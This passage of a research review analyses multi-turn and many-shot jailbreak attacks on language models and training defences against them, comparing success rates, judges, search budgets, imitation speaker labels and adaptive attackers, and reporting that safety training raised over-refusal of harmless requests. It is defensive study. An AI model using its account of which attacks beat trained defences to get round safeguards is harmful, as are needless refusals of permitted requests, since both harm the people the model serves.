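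The earlier formula for failures over several turns, 1 − (1 − p)^k, also gives a baseline for multi-turn attacks, where k is the number of independent attempts and p is the chance that each one succeeds. If p = 0.1 and k = 8, the baseline is about 57%. An eight-turn attack that works 57% of the time is therefore no more effective than eight separate messages that each work 10% of the time. Comparing it with a single message would make the conversation look nearly six times as dangerous.

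Real attempts aren't independent in this way, because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. If a model always answers 10% of harmful requests and never answers the rest, the success rate is still 10% after eight tries. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, gives success rates for one, five and ten tries, so we can check the formula. On one older set of attacks, GPT-4.1 mini failed 40.2% of the time on the first try. The formula then predicts a 99.4% failure rate within ten tries, but the measured rate was 55.7%. On another set, Llama 3.1 8B went from 6.3% to 23.8%, where the formula gives 47.8%. Retries clearly help attackers, but a fair baseline has to come from repeating the single-turn requests, because applying the formula to the average success rate gives too high a figure.

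*MT-JailBench* shows how much search can inflate reported success. The benchmark runs five published multi-turn attacks against four models, first with their original settings and up to 50 interactions, then with at most ten interactions and no restarts. Under the tighter limit, the success rates of three attacks fell by 12 to 36 percentage points. The other two changed by only −7.5 to +5 points, so the size of the search can't fully explain why multi-turn attacks work.

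The choice of judge, which decides what counts as harmful, affected some attacks even more. One attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% with its own judge to 17.6% when three judges had to agree. With the smaller budget and stricter judging combined, the five attacks succeeded 8% to 25% of the time on GPT-5, compared with 24% to 81% under their original conditions. The best attack on GPT-4o still succeeded 67.3% of the time. However, these comparisons are all between multi-turn attacks, and the benchmark does not test ten single-turn attempts.

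The comparison by Song and colleagues is the hardest to reconcile with the retry argument. They allowed one attempt per prompt and compared single-turn prompts with conversations of two to six turns that had the same harmful aims. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap widened with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single-turn prompts succeeded least often, the success rate of six-turn conversations was up to 44.8 points higher.

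But "one attempt" is misleading here, because the researchers had already generated candidate multi-turn prompts, tried them on several models and kept those that usually worked. In effect, much of the retrying happened before the test. The single-turn prompts came from a different generator, and the paper doesn't describe the same selection for them. Picking out the categories where single-turn prompts did worst also tends to exaggerate the difference.

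A smaller test avoids most of this problem. Song and colleagues took 50 harmful requests that were not in their dataset and had their generators, without further training, turn them into conversations. The table gives the success rates for a single attempt.

| Model tested | Original request, 1 turn | 2 to 6 turns | 7 to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
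| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The conversations succeeded more often than the original single-turn requests on all three models, but the rise was modest and uneven. On Llama, longer conversations succeeded less often than shorter ones. The single-turn rates are rough, because with only 50 requests, 8% is four successes. Some of the difference could also come from the generators' skill, since they had been trained to write effective attacks and the original requests were plain.

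The automatic judges are another reason for doubt. On the full benchmark, one put the success rate against the DeepSeek model at 83.3% and another at 26.6%, for the same prompts. When people checked a sample, they found that the first judge had marked 60% of the harmless replies as harmful, and that the second matched the human verdict only 13% of the time.

This evidence suggests that spreading a request over several turns gives an attacker an advantage beyond extra tries, though a smaller one than the headline rates imply. That advantage need not come from length. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found that prompts with identical content can have different outcomes depending on how the input is arranged. Protection against single-turn attacks did not guarantee protection against multi-turn ones, or vice versa. Length alone can't easily explain failures in both directions.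 The paper still recommends investing in multi-turn datasets, since training might have to cover different arrangements of a request even if it doesn't have to include long examples.

The retry argument also can't explain why longer documents made the Llama models less safe in the tests by Lu, Cheng and colleagues, because lengthening a single prompt doesn't give a model more turns in which to fail.

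### Getting lost in ordinary conversations

Models also get worse at harmless tasks when a conversation has several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), a simulated user revealed the details of each task over several messages instead of giving them in one complete instruction. Average performance fell from 90% to 65%. Every model tested got worse, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the strongest available. Models that made a mistake early on tended not to recover.

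The drop appeared in conversations of only two turns. Older safety datasets and much ordinary training data contain longer conversations than that, so a shortage of very long examples probably isn't the cause. Safety could suffer in the same way if it also depends on piecing together what a user wants. A model may lose track of a harmful aim spread over several messages as easily as it loses track of the details of a programming task, even if the aim would be obvious in a single message.

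*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes the original explanation that performance drops mainly because models become less reliable over several turns. It argues that models misread what the user means, partly because the simulated users are passive and don't correct the models' wrong assumptions. Rewriting the user's input to make the intention clearer recovered much of the lost performance in a range of models, so they could evidently still do the task when it was stated more clearly.

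This explanation fits the failures Fu and colleagues found when newer models had to infer a harmful aim. It fits failures on explicit requests less well, because the model doesn't have to infer the aim.

A general decline should also make models worse at carrying out harmful requests. A strict judge counts a reply as a success only if it gives real help, and to give that help the model must have followed the conversation well enough. A model that is only confused should often produce something useless, as Grok 4 Fast did in the tests by Hadeliya and colleagues.

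*ShallowDefend* provides some indirect evidence that safety failures in multi-turn conversations can be fixed without first fixing the general decline in conversation quality. Once the models had been told to state a decision before replying, training raised the average safety of Llama 3.1 8B from 66.3% to 90.4% and that of Qwen3 8B from 71.8% to 93.4%. Their scores for the quality of ordinary multi-turn conversation, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose only from 5.61 to 5.86 and from 7.33 to 7.36. These results don't show what caused the original safety failures.

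A direct test would pair each harmful task with an equally difficult harmless one. Each task would appear once as a complete message and once spread over several turns, with the same final request. Researchers would measure how well the model completes the harmless tasks, how often it refuses the harmful ones, and whether it can correctly state the user's aim when asked. If it fails to refuse mainly in conversations where it also gets the aim wrong, and a plain summary of the conversation restores both its refusals and its grasp of the aim, the decline is general. If it completes the harmless tasks as well over several turns as in one message and can name the harmful aim, but helps anyway, the conversation has weakened refusal in particular.

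## Does training on many-shot examples change the slope?

Three groups of researchers have trained models on prompts full of bad examples, and their results conflict. Anil and colleagues at Anthropic found that the training made harmful replies less likely overall, but each extra shot still had about as much effect as before. Ackerman and Panickssery found that the effect of extra shots mostly disappeared in a different model. Nina Panickssery worked on both papers. Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that its training largely neutralised prompts of up to 256 shots, but it did not measure a slope.

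| Study | Model | Shots in training | Shots in testing | Training data | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning | Claude 2.0 family | 1 to 10 | 1 to 30 | Good replies after good and bad examples, up to 1.07 billion tokens | Summed NLL | Intercept rose, slope about the same |
| Anil and colleagues, reinforcement learning | A smaller Claude 2.0 model | Up to 10 | About 30 | Many-shot prompts mixed with general ones, 200 steps | Summed NLL | Intercept rose, slope about the same |
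| Ackerman and Panickssery | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8 to 65 | 0 to 48 | About 4,000 examples | NLL per token, and judges' verdicts on replies | Slope gone on three of four datasets |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Llama 3.1 | Not stated | Up to 256 | Safe replies after unsafe examples | Rates of unsafe replies and false refusals | Attacks largely neutralised, slope not measured |

The slope matters most, because a higher intercept only postpones failure.

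### Anthropic's training on up to ten shots

Ordinary safety training had raised the intercept of the Claude curves without lowering their slope. Anil and colleagues then tried training aimed at many-shot prompts.

For the supervised version, the researchers built prompts of one to ten shots. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, giving eight combinations, and the target reply was good in all of them. The good answers came from existing preference data, and a model without harmlessness training wrote the bad ones. The researchers included harmless contexts to preserve the model's ability to use long prompts.

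They tested the model at several points during training, on prompts of up to 30 shots. As training went on, harmful replies became less likely at every number of shots, but adding shots still made them more likely at about the same rate. The result was similar whether the questions were harmful or harmless.

The curve for good replies did flatten. Before training, good examples in the context made a good reply more likely, but after enough training they made no difference, because the model had already learned what such replies look like. So supervised fine-tuning can remove a slope, and here it did so out to 30 shots, three times the length of the longest training prompt. It didn't remove the slope for harmful replies, which the training never targeted directly. Raising the probability of one good reply lowers the total probability of all other replies, but it doesn't determine how their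 probabilities change as more examples are added.

Anil and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning, starting with a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet been through this stage. They replaced the harmlessness prompts in the usual mix with many-shot prompts of up to ten shots, and a separate preference model penalised harmful replies to these prompts. Again the intercept rose and the slope did not change. Increasing many-shot prompts to as much as half of the mix made no qualitative difference.

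In this experiment, the good test replies also became less likely. Anil and colleagues think the model's style had moved away from the style of those replies. If so, a change of style may also explain part of the higher intercept for harmful replies, since the model didn't write those either.

None of the training prompts was long. If the shots were about 340 tokens each, as in the longest attacks on Claude 2.0, ten of them would come to 3,400 tokens, a twentieth of the length of those attacks. The claim that such training fails at arbitrary lengths is an extrapolation from 30 shots. The published results for the trained models are all NLL curves, with no count of how often the models gave harmful replies. Anil and colleagues say their results don't rule out that a qualitatively different kind of fine-tuning would work, though they expect it to be hard to do without side effects.

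### Longer prompts and a flatter curve

Ackerman and Panickssery further trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. The training covered two kinds of bad behaviour, answering harmful questions and insulting the user. The ranges they give imply that about 2,400 of the roughly 4,000 training examples were many-shot prompts. The rest were ordinary conversations and number puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from examples in the context.

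They also varied the labels marking who was speaking in the many-shot training prompts. Half the prompts had the special labels that chat models rely on to separate the user's words from the assistant's, and half had imitations. A company that hosts a model can strip the real labels out of anything a user types, a defence called input sanitisation, so that an invented conversation can use only imitations.

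The table shows the slopes and the share of replies that two AI judges found appropriate at the largest number of shots (28 for the third dataset and 48 for the others). The paper gives a falling curve a negative slope. The signs are reversed here, so a positive slope still means erosion, and a negative one means that extra shots made the harmful reply less likely.

| Dataset | Slope before, imitation labels | Slope after, imitation labels | Slope after, real labels | Appropriate replies, real labels |
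|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions 1 (used in training) | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 54–56% → 98% |
| Harmful questions 2 (new) | 0.003 | −0.003 | −0.010 | 71% → 99% |
| Harmful questions 3 (new) | 0.007 | −0.001 | −0.002 | 78–79% → 96% |
| Insults (used in training) | 0.013 | −0.005 | −0.001 | 3–4% → 97–100% |

With real labels, the slopes on the three sets of harmful questions were steeper before training than after, while the slope on insults was 0.013 both times. The margins of error are 0.001 or 0.002, so most of these changes are too large to be noise.

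The training worked on two datasets the model had never seen, which suggests that the model learned more than a list of forbidden questions. Surprisingly, the only dataset with a clear remaining slope was one the model had trained on, though 98% of replies on that dataset were still appropriate at 48 shots.

On the second set of harmful questions, the trained model became safer as the number of bad examples grew. This would be expected if the model had learned to treat a long run of bad examples as a sign of an attack. Lowering its starting odds of behaving badly couldn't alone produce this trend. Arora and colleagues suggested that instruction-tuning may be too small to change more than those odds, but here 4,000 examples seem to have been enough.

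### Costs of the training

The model kept its useful in-context learning in these tests. In one task, it saw strings of sixteen ones and zeros, each followed by the matching string of "odds" and "evens", and had to work out the rule without instructions. It performed equally well before and after training. After training, it refused fewer harmless requests on an over-refusal test, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, fell from 7.85 to 7.73, which is within the margin of error.

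When the judges compared the two models' replies side by side after long harmless conversations, they preferred the untrained model 52% to 59% of the time and the trained one 18% to 23% of the time. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to style. The trained model gave fewer lists and explanations, perhaps because the ordinary conversations in its training were not very varied. For refusals on one dataset, the judges preferred the trained model by a wide margin, apparently because it explained its refusals while the untrained one gave a stock apology.

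None of these tests covers legitimate tasks that need harmful examples, such as content moderation, where training a model to resist such examples would do the most damage. The number task involves nothing harmful, and the over-refusal test uses single requests.

The researchers also tried training the model on some of the bad answers inside the prompts, as well as on the good reply at the end. This flattened the slopes very effectively, but they dropped the method because the model might have been learning to misbehave even though its replies looked fine. This concern also suggests that a flat slope isn't enough by itself. A model that has already learned to predict harmful answers has little left to learn about them from the context, so its curve could be both flat and dangerously low.

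### A context window sixteen times longer

Ackerman and Panickssery give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens and chose their prompt lengths to fit. But Meta's model card lists 128k tokens for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The tests therefore stopped at about a sixteenth of that length.

On the dataset where a slope remained, the researchers project that the trained model would start to fail at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. That is a quarter of the model's window, not four times the window as they state, so anyone could test the projection by running a 256-shot prompt. At the same 125 tokens per shot, the full window would hold about 1,000 shots.

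The estimate is unreliable because the trained model's slope is so shallow that any forecast depends almost entirely on where one sets the failure point. The estimate assumes that failures begin when NLL per token falls to about 1. But with imitation labels, the untrained model's NLL on this dataset was already slightly below 1 at 48 shots, and 99% of its replies were still appropriate. If the trained model's NLL could fall that far without failures, extending its line suggests that failures would begin at more than 10,000 shots. With real labels, the untrained model failed nearly half the time and had an even lower NLL, which the trained model would need several hundred thousand shots to reach.

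### What Meta measured

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta included examples of safe behaviour after unsafe demonstrations in its supervised fine-tuning, which sharply reduced unsafe replies even at 256 shots and had little effect on false refusals. This result comes from a developer's own training process, and 256 shots is more than five times as many as Ackerman and Panickssery tested.

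Meta's result is hard to compare with the other two, though. The rate of unsafe replies can stay near zero while their underlying probability climbs, as it did for Claude 2.0 over the first eight shots. A low rate at 256 shots is useful protection at that length, but it doesn't show whether the probability stays constant or climbs from a starting point so low that unsafe replies are still rare. Meta also doesn't say how many shots its training examples had, so its result can't separate the effect of long examples from the effect of examples of this kind at any length.

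This also conflicts with the tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Meta released that model with the training just described, yet before any further training it replied appropriately to only 3% or 4% of the insult prompts at 48 shots, and to little more than half of the prompts in one set of harmful questions.

Insults may be a special case, because insulting a user who asked a harmless question isn't among the 13 hazards on which Meta trained its separate safety classifier. That doesn't explain the results on harmful questions. Meta's charted rates are for its 405-billion-parameter model, and the training may have worked less well on the smaller one. It may also not have carried over to prompts unlike Meta's own. "Neutralised" is too strong a word for the whole Llama 3.1 family.

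Meta's own testers were more cautious. They found that multi-turn conversations mostly led to more harmful replies, particularly when a user escalated gradually, and that recovery could be difficult once a model had started to produce harmful content. They expected this to become a bigger problem as context windows grew. Some of their tests used earlier versions of the models, so later training may have fixed some of the failures they saw.

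### Why the slopes differ

Longer training examples may well help, and they are the obvious explanation for the different results, but the failure at Anthropic seems to have begun within the range of lengths that training covered. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on longer prompts and tested no prompts longer than those, though some were shorter. Anil and colleagues tested at up to three times the training length. If missing length were the whole problem, the Claude curves should have flattened between one and ten shots, where the model had plenty of practice, and started to fall again after ten. Anil and colleagues mention no such bend and describe a slope that training left largely unaffected.

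Ackerman and Panickssery give a different reason. They attribute the result to the training prompts with imitation labels, and say that without these the trained model doesn't generalise beyond its training set. This is plausible, because a model that sees the same trick in many formats has to learn what the formats have in common. But their tables include no scores for a model trained without the imitation labels, so readers can't check the comparison. A failure to generalise also doesn't obviously explain why the slope of the Claude curves didn't change on prompts much like those in training.

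The amount of training can't be the reason. Even if each of the 4,000 examples had filled 8,192 tokens, they would total about 33 million tokens, or 3% of what Anthropic's supervised run used.

Model size could matter. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from their context, so a small Llama model may have had a shallower slope for training to remove. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their model was too weak to interpret some of the imitation labels, which would have made the untrained model look safer. They expect training's advantage over input sanitisation to be greater in larger models. None of these studies ran the same training on models of several sizes, so the effect of size remains a guess.

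### Whether the two slopes measure the same thing

Anil and colleagues add up the NLL over all the tokens of a harmful reply, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery average it per token. This sounds like an important difference but probably isn't. Dividing by a fixed length L turns the formula into

NLL / L = (C / L) n^(−α) + K / L

which has the same α. When replies vary in length, a sum gives the long ones more weight, and that could shift the fitted slope a little. It is unlikely to make one disappear.

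The way each pair of constants was fitted may matter more. Anil and colleagues' formula includes a floor, K. Ackerman and Panickssery fit a straight line to the logarithm of NLL, which leaves no room for one. If training raises the floor, a straight line will register that as a flatter slope, since the steepness of the curve on logarithmic axes is

α × C n^(−α) / (C n^(−α) + K)

With C = 8 and α = 0.25, the illustrative values used earlier, the first term of the formula is 4 at 16 shots. The steepness there is 0.25 if K = 0 but 0.125 if K = 4, although α hasn't changed. Some of the flattening in Llama could therefore come from a higher floor. That would be just as good for safety, and Anil and colleagues name a higher K as one of the two things an effective defence should achieve. They saw no significant change in K in their own models, but their curves for harmful questions fit on an axis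 running from about 250 to 310, and it is hard to estimate three constants from a curve that falls by a fifth at most.

A floor can't explain the negative slopes, however. Adding a constant to a falling curve makes it flatter but never makes it rise.

A bigger problem affects both studies. The NLL of a whole reply combines two quantities:

NLL = −log P(the model starts to comply) − log P(the rest of the reply, given that start)

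Safety depends mostly on the first term. The second depends largely on wording, and a model gets better at predicting the wording of a kind of answer as it reads more examples, whether or not it would give such an answer itself. Suppose a reply has an NLL of 280 and training cuts the probability of complying from one half to one in a thousand. The NLL rises by log 500, or about 6.2, which is only 2% of the total, so the curve barely moves even though the model now rarely fails.

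The insult tests on the untrained Llama model show how loose the connection is. Between 4 and 48 shots, appropriate replies fell from 58% to 3% or 4%. Over the same range the fitted line for NLL per token fell by only about 5% or 10%, depending on whether the logarithms are natural or base 10. (This assumes that each slope is the change per doubling of shots, which is the reading that makes the paper's intercepts and final values agree.)

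So the slope in the Claude models may have stayed the same partly because they kept learning how harmful answers are worded. Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply supports this explanation, because such training would barely change the later tokens or their share of the slope. If so, the 2024 result is weaker evidence against training than it first appears. It shows that the probability of particular harmful replies kept rising with more shots, but not that the trained models became more willing to comply.

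This argument makes the Llama result harder to explain. Ackerman and Panickssery also measured whole replies, but found that the slope vanished on three datasets. Perhaps two trends cancelled out, with the wording of harmful answers becoming more predictable while the model became less likely to start one. That would fit a model that treats bad examples as a signal not to copy them. At least up to 48 shots, the near-perfect rates of appropriate replies are better evidence than the slopes that the training worked.

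### An experiment that could decide

Llama 3.1 8B would be a good model for a direct comparison because its weights are public, its real context window is long enough, and Ackerman and Panickssery needed only one H100 at a time to fine-tune it. Researchers would train four copies on the same number of tokens, two with at most ten shots per prompt and two with up to 250. Within each pair, one copy would train only on real labels and the other on a mixture of real and imitation labels. Researchers would then test all four on prompts of up to 1,000 shots, including kinds of bad behaviour absent from training.

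If length is what matters, the copies trained on 250 shots should stay safe at much higher shot counts than those trained on ten, regardless of the labels used in training. If the varied labels matter, a copy trained on ten shots with mixed labels should stay safe far beyond ten. If in-context learning overrides training of any length, compliance should rise again in all four copies somewhere before 1,000 shots, and the extra training should only change where that happens.

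The researchers would need to measure the probability of starting to comply separately from the probability of the rest of the reply, and to sample replies and count the harmful ones. They should also fit the curves with and without a floor. A fifth copy, trained on long harmless contexts that each end in a harmful request and a refusal, would help show whether safety training lacks long contexts or bad examples. If that copy resisted many-shot prompts as well as the others did, it would strongly support the idea that refusals had never been taught in long contexts. If it failed, the Llama training helped because it gave the model practice at ignoring bad examples, which would do little for a long conversation that contains none.

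The last test would use legitimate tasks that need harmful examples. A model that passes the attack tests but refuses these tasks has lost some of the in-context learning that the training was supposed to preserve.

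## What training on multi-turn dialogues has and has not fixed

The many-shot experiments put invented exchanges into a single message. Multi-turn training instead uses conversations in which a user works towards a harmful aim over several messages, and the model learns to refuse along the way. This has cut attack success rates, often by more than half. The results are good evidence about multi-turn data, but only weak evidence about long data, because the conversations average just five to seven turns.

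### How the dialogues are made

Researchers have models write most of this data. They start with a harmful request from an existing dataset. One model plays a user who works up to the request gradually, a second model replies, and a third scores each reply for harm. When the simulated user gets a harmful reply, the researchers replace it with a safe one.

Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, used this procedure to build XGuard-Train, a set of 30,000 conversations based on 10,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak. The conversations average 5.10 turns, nearly the same as the 5.08 in the older SafeMTData, which has only 1,680 safe dialogues.

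*X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added harmful replies to the SafeMTData conversations for use in preference optimisation. A second 2026 paper named *TRACE* reports that another preference set, released with an attack called Red Queen, has 11,200 multi-turn pairs with safe replies written by Llama 3.1 405B.

Both replies in a pair usually come at the turn where the harm appears. Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MUSE*, also made pairs for earlier turns. Their search program tried many continuations of each conversation and recorded, for every turn, the ratio

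risk = successful attacks through this turn / all attempts through this turn

A turn with a high ratio got a safer reply even if the original reply was harmless. This was meant to make the model careful before the user asks for anything dangerous. The paper gives the threshold as 5, but this ratio can't exceed 1, so it is unclear how risky a turn had to be.

The table gives one result for each dataset. For XGuard-Train, "before" means a model trained only on general data.

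| Training data | Examples | Turns per dialogue | Model and test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMTData, supervised | 1,680 | 5.08 on average | Llama 3 8B, mean of three attacks | 39.2% → 9.3% |
| XGuard-Train | 14,000 of the 30,000 | 5.10 on average | Llama 3.1 8B, the attack behind SafeMTData | 44.0% → 18.9% |
| MUSE | – | At most 5 | Llama 3 8B, mean of three attacks | 20.3% → 0.8% |
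| SaFeR-Steer (images and text) | 12,934, then 2,000 | 6.23, then 7.28 on average; at most 10 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B, mean over four dialogue lengths | 34.8% → 15.3% |

The rows can't be compared with one another, so only the change within each paper means much. Three of these papers report how often the attack behind SafeMTData succeeded on Llama 3 8B before any extra training: 14.0% of the time according to Yan and colleagues, 58.5% according to Lu, Liu and colleagues, and 79.0% according to Rahman and colleagues. Different judges and search budgets could account for these differences.

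### Recorded conversations and the model's own

Suppose a cooking assistant learns from a transcript in which the user mentions a nut allergy, asks for a salad and then asks for a dressing:

- Recorded conversation: allergy → salad without nuts → suggest a nut-free dressing.
- The model's own conversation: allergy → salad with walnuts → correct the salad before anything else.

In the transcript, the salad is always safe, so the model learns only to suggest a suitable dressing. If it later forgets the allergy and adds walnuts, it is in a situation the transcript never covered.

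Li and colleagues make the same point formally. Let h be the history of a conversation, including the model's earlier replies. Training on transcripts lowers the average loss over a fixed collection D, while training on the model's own conversations lowers it over the histories that the model π helps to produce:

transcripts: average of loss(π, h) for h drawn from D

own conversations: average of loss(π, h) for h drawn from d_π

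The distribution d_π changes whenever the model changes, but D stays the same.

Filtering widens the gap. Hu and colleagues kept a supervised dialogue only if every reply in it was safe. If a model gives an unsafe reply one time in ten, independently each time, about 47% of its seven-turn conversations contain an unsafe reply before the last one. The filtered transcripts contain none, so they give the model many examples of staying safe but no examples of recovering after an unsafe reply.

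*MUSE* provides a rough check on how much it matters which model wrote the training replies. Llama 3 8B wrote the replies in its training conversations, and training on them cut the success rate of the paper's own attack on that model from 36.0% to 1.5%, a 96% reduction. The rate fell by 88% on Llama 3 70B (from 44.5% to 5.5%), but by only 39% on Qwen2.5 7B (from 78.5% to 47.5%). The data therefore worked nearly as well on a larger model from the same family, but much less well on a model from another company. The Qwen model was also easier to attack before training, so the source of the replies may not explain the whole difference.

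### SaFeR-Steer

Hu and colleagues tested both approaches on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. They used a model to expand single-turn questions about images into conversations of up to ten turns. Some conversations were harmless throughout, some hid a harmful aim, and some were open attacks. For the supervised stage, GPT-4o mini rewrote the user's messages and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the replies.

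In the reinforcement learning stage the model wrote its own replies. A "tutor" model scored each one for safety, usefulness and faithfulness, and then wrote the user's next message in response to it. The reward for a whole conversation was

R = λ · min(r_t) + (1 − λ) · mean(r_t)

where r_t is the combined score of reply t, from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much the worst reply counts. Suppose seven replies score 1 and an eighth scores 0. The mean is 0.875, which hides the failure, but with λ = 0.5 the reward drops to 0.44. The model produced five versions of each conversation, and training favoured those that beat the average of the five.

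The table compares the result with the original models and the three strongest methods that used single-turn data. The figures are pass rates averaged over five tests.

| Model and training | Safety, single-turn | Safety, multi-turn | Change in points | Helpfulness, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, original | 48.3 | 12.6 | −35.8 | 27.1 |
| 3B, TIS | 73.2 | 26.9 | −46.3 | 27.0 |
| 3B, SPA-VL | 73.5 | 23.8 | −49.7 | 36.7 |
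| 3B, SaFeR-VLM | 72.0 | 32.4 | −39.6 | 46.7 |
| 3B, SaFeR-Steer | 81.8 | 55.6 | −26.3 | 70.3 |
| 7B, original | 56.2 | 24.7 | −31.6 | 46.5 |
| 7B, TIS | 82.5 | 36.7 | −45.8 | 33.2 |
| 7B, SPA-VL | 77.1 | 37.3 | −39.9 | 52.5 |
| 7B, SaFeR-VLM | 74.5 | 55.2 | −19.3 | 63.8 |
| 7B, SaFeR-Steer | 87.9 | 64.9 | −23.0 | 72.4 |

Hu and colleagues summarise these results by saying that methods trained on single-turn data lose over 40% of their safety in conversation. They mean percentage points, and three of the six single-turn results here show a drop that large. The 7B version of SaFeR-VLM lost only 19 points, fewer than SaFeR-Steer did.

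The size of the drop also depends on the pass rules, which differ between the single-turn and multi-turn tests. A judge model scored each reply from −3 to 3, and only negative scores meant harm. A correct refusal that lectured the user got 2, and a bare refusal got 0. A single-turn reply needed a 3 to pass, while a conversation needed an average of at least 2.8. So a five-turn conversation with three perfect replies and two refusals that lecture the user averages 2.6 and fails the safety test, though none of its replies is harmful.

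The paper also reports results that depend less on manners. In one check, a conversation failed only when a reply scored below zero. Training raised the estimated share of conversations that would reach ten turns without failing from 9% to 80%. For the 3B model, the share of conversations with any unsafe reply fell from 82% to 32%. The share that failed at the last turn fell from 56% to under 3%, so nearly all the remaining failures came earlier. Perhaps the final message tends to make the aim plain, and the trained model still struggles with the vaguer messages before it.

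### Single-turn and multi-turn data compared

Hu and colleagues also trained the 3B model on single-turn data with the same two stages. Supervised fine-tuning raised multi-turn safety from 12.6 to 21.8, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 17.1. With multi-turn data, the same stages raised it to 41.6 and then to 55.5. This is fairly strong but not conclusive evidence that training on single-turn examples with ordinary methods doesn't carry over well to multi-turn dialogues. A six-turn dialogue contains six replies to learn from, so if the two sets had equal numbers of examples, the multi-turn set had far more text.

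Supervised training on transcripts supplied 29 of the 43 points gained, which is somewhat surprising given the argument about a model's own mistakes. When the researchers skipped this stage and used only reinforcement learning, the model reached just 24.5. When they kept both stages but stopped the tutor from adapting its messages, the final score fell by only 4.5 points.

Multi-turn training also improved single-turn safety. Supervised training on the dialogues raised the 3B model's score on single-turn tests to 79.9, higher than any method trained on single-turn data, even though only 4% of the dialogues had one or two turns. This is probably because every conversation has a first turn. Better replies from Gemini 3 Pro may also have helped, since the other methods used different data.

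*X-Boundary* contains another comparison, on text. Lu, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to suppress harmful content, first with single-turn examples only and then with conversations based on SafeMTData added. The average success rate of three multi-turn attacks fell from 59.2% to 34.8% with the single-turn examples and to 11.0% with both. The single-turn examples alone therefore produced about half of the improvement, but this share varied a lot between attacks. They cut the success rate of one attack from 39.5% to 11.5%, but that of the attack used to create SafeMTData only from 76.0% to 63.0%.

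A shortage of multi-turn examples therefore seems to cause part of the problem, separately from the lack of very long examples. Li and colleagues got large reductions from single-turn examples alone by changing the training objective, so how much the shortage matters depends on the training method.

### Attacks absent from training

Training a model on one kind of conversation usually helps it resist attacks that use other kinds. On Llama 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning on SafeMTData reduced the success rate of the attack used to create that dataset from 58.5% to 19.5%. It also reduced the success rates of two attacks from other groups, from 25.0% to 0.5% and from 34.0% to 8.0%. In *MUSE*, the success rates of two attacks that were not used to create the training data fell from 11% to 0% and from 14% to 1% on the same model.

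Transfer looks worse in a direct comparison. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on general data, either alone or with one of the two safety datasets, and then tested the models on attacks from both datasets.

| Training | SafeMTData's attack, Llama | XGuard-Train's attack, Llama | SafeMTData's attack, Qwen | XGuard-Train's attack, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 44.0% | 80.5% | 21.4% | 79.2% |
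| With SafeMTData | 8.9% | 93.7% | 8.8% | 77.4% |
| With XGuard-Train | 18.9% | 52.2% | 18.2% | 40.9% |

Each dataset worked best against the attack that produced it. On Qwen, neither gave much protection against the other's attack. The Llama figures of 93.7% and 52.2% for XGuard-Train's attack come from a larger search budget than the 80.5% above them, so that column understates the benefit of training.

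Training on conversations also gives uneven protection against single messages in unusual formats. Yan and colleagues found that an attack based on translation into other languages succeeded 80.0% of the time on Llama 3 8B before their training and 42.5% after it. On Qwen2.5 7B, its success rate stayed at about 75%. The success rate of an attack that disguises requests as code hardly changed on either model. Training on conversations evidently doesn't teach a model to recognise a harmful aim in every form.

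Starting the training at earlier turns helped Qwen2.5 7B resist one unfamiliar attack, the one behind SafeMTData. Ordinary preference optimisation lowered the model's failure rate from 57.0% to 38.5%, while *MUSE*'s version, with the earlier turns, lowered it to 14.5%. The two Llama models had little room for improvement, and their failure rates under the two versions were within 4 percentage points of each other.

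### Attackers who adapt

The gains shrink, and sometimes disappear, when the attacker adapts to refusals. Training Llama 3 8B on SafeMTData cut the success rates of two existing attacks from 79.0% to 21.4% and from 60.0% to 12.0%. But Rahman and colleagues' adaptive attack succeeded 91.8% of the time against the trained model, compared with 85.5% against the original.

That comparison is a bit unfair, because the researchers had tuned their attack's settings on a model trained with SafeMTData. Even so, SafeMTData is a weak defence if tuning an attack against it is enough to defeat it.

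Training on XGuard-Train, the dataset introduced in *X-Teaming*, worked better but still not well. *X-Teaming* reports that the attack succeeded against the trained Llama 3.1 8B 22.6% of the time in its text and 52.2% in its results table, with a note that the second figure uses the larger search budget. If the budget explains the difference, the extra attempts more than doubled the success rate. Some of that increase would come from retries alone, as with any multi-turn attack.

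Hu and colleagues took the obvious step of training against an adaptive attacker, but their main test uses a fixed set of held-out dialogues. Although the fall in unsafe replies is encouraging, it doesn't show how SaFeR-Steer would fare against an attacker who studied it and kept trying.

### The cost in refusals

Multi-turn safety data can make models refuse far too much. Lu, Liu and colleagues measured this with four sets of harmless prompts that sound risky, such as a question about the harmful effects of meth on the body. The table gives the average attack success rate over three multi-turn attacks, and then the average over-refusal rate.

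| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.2% / 9.4% | 59.2% / 8.2% | 53.2% / 12.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% / 37.2% | 15.0% / 46.7% | 25.8% / 45.9% |
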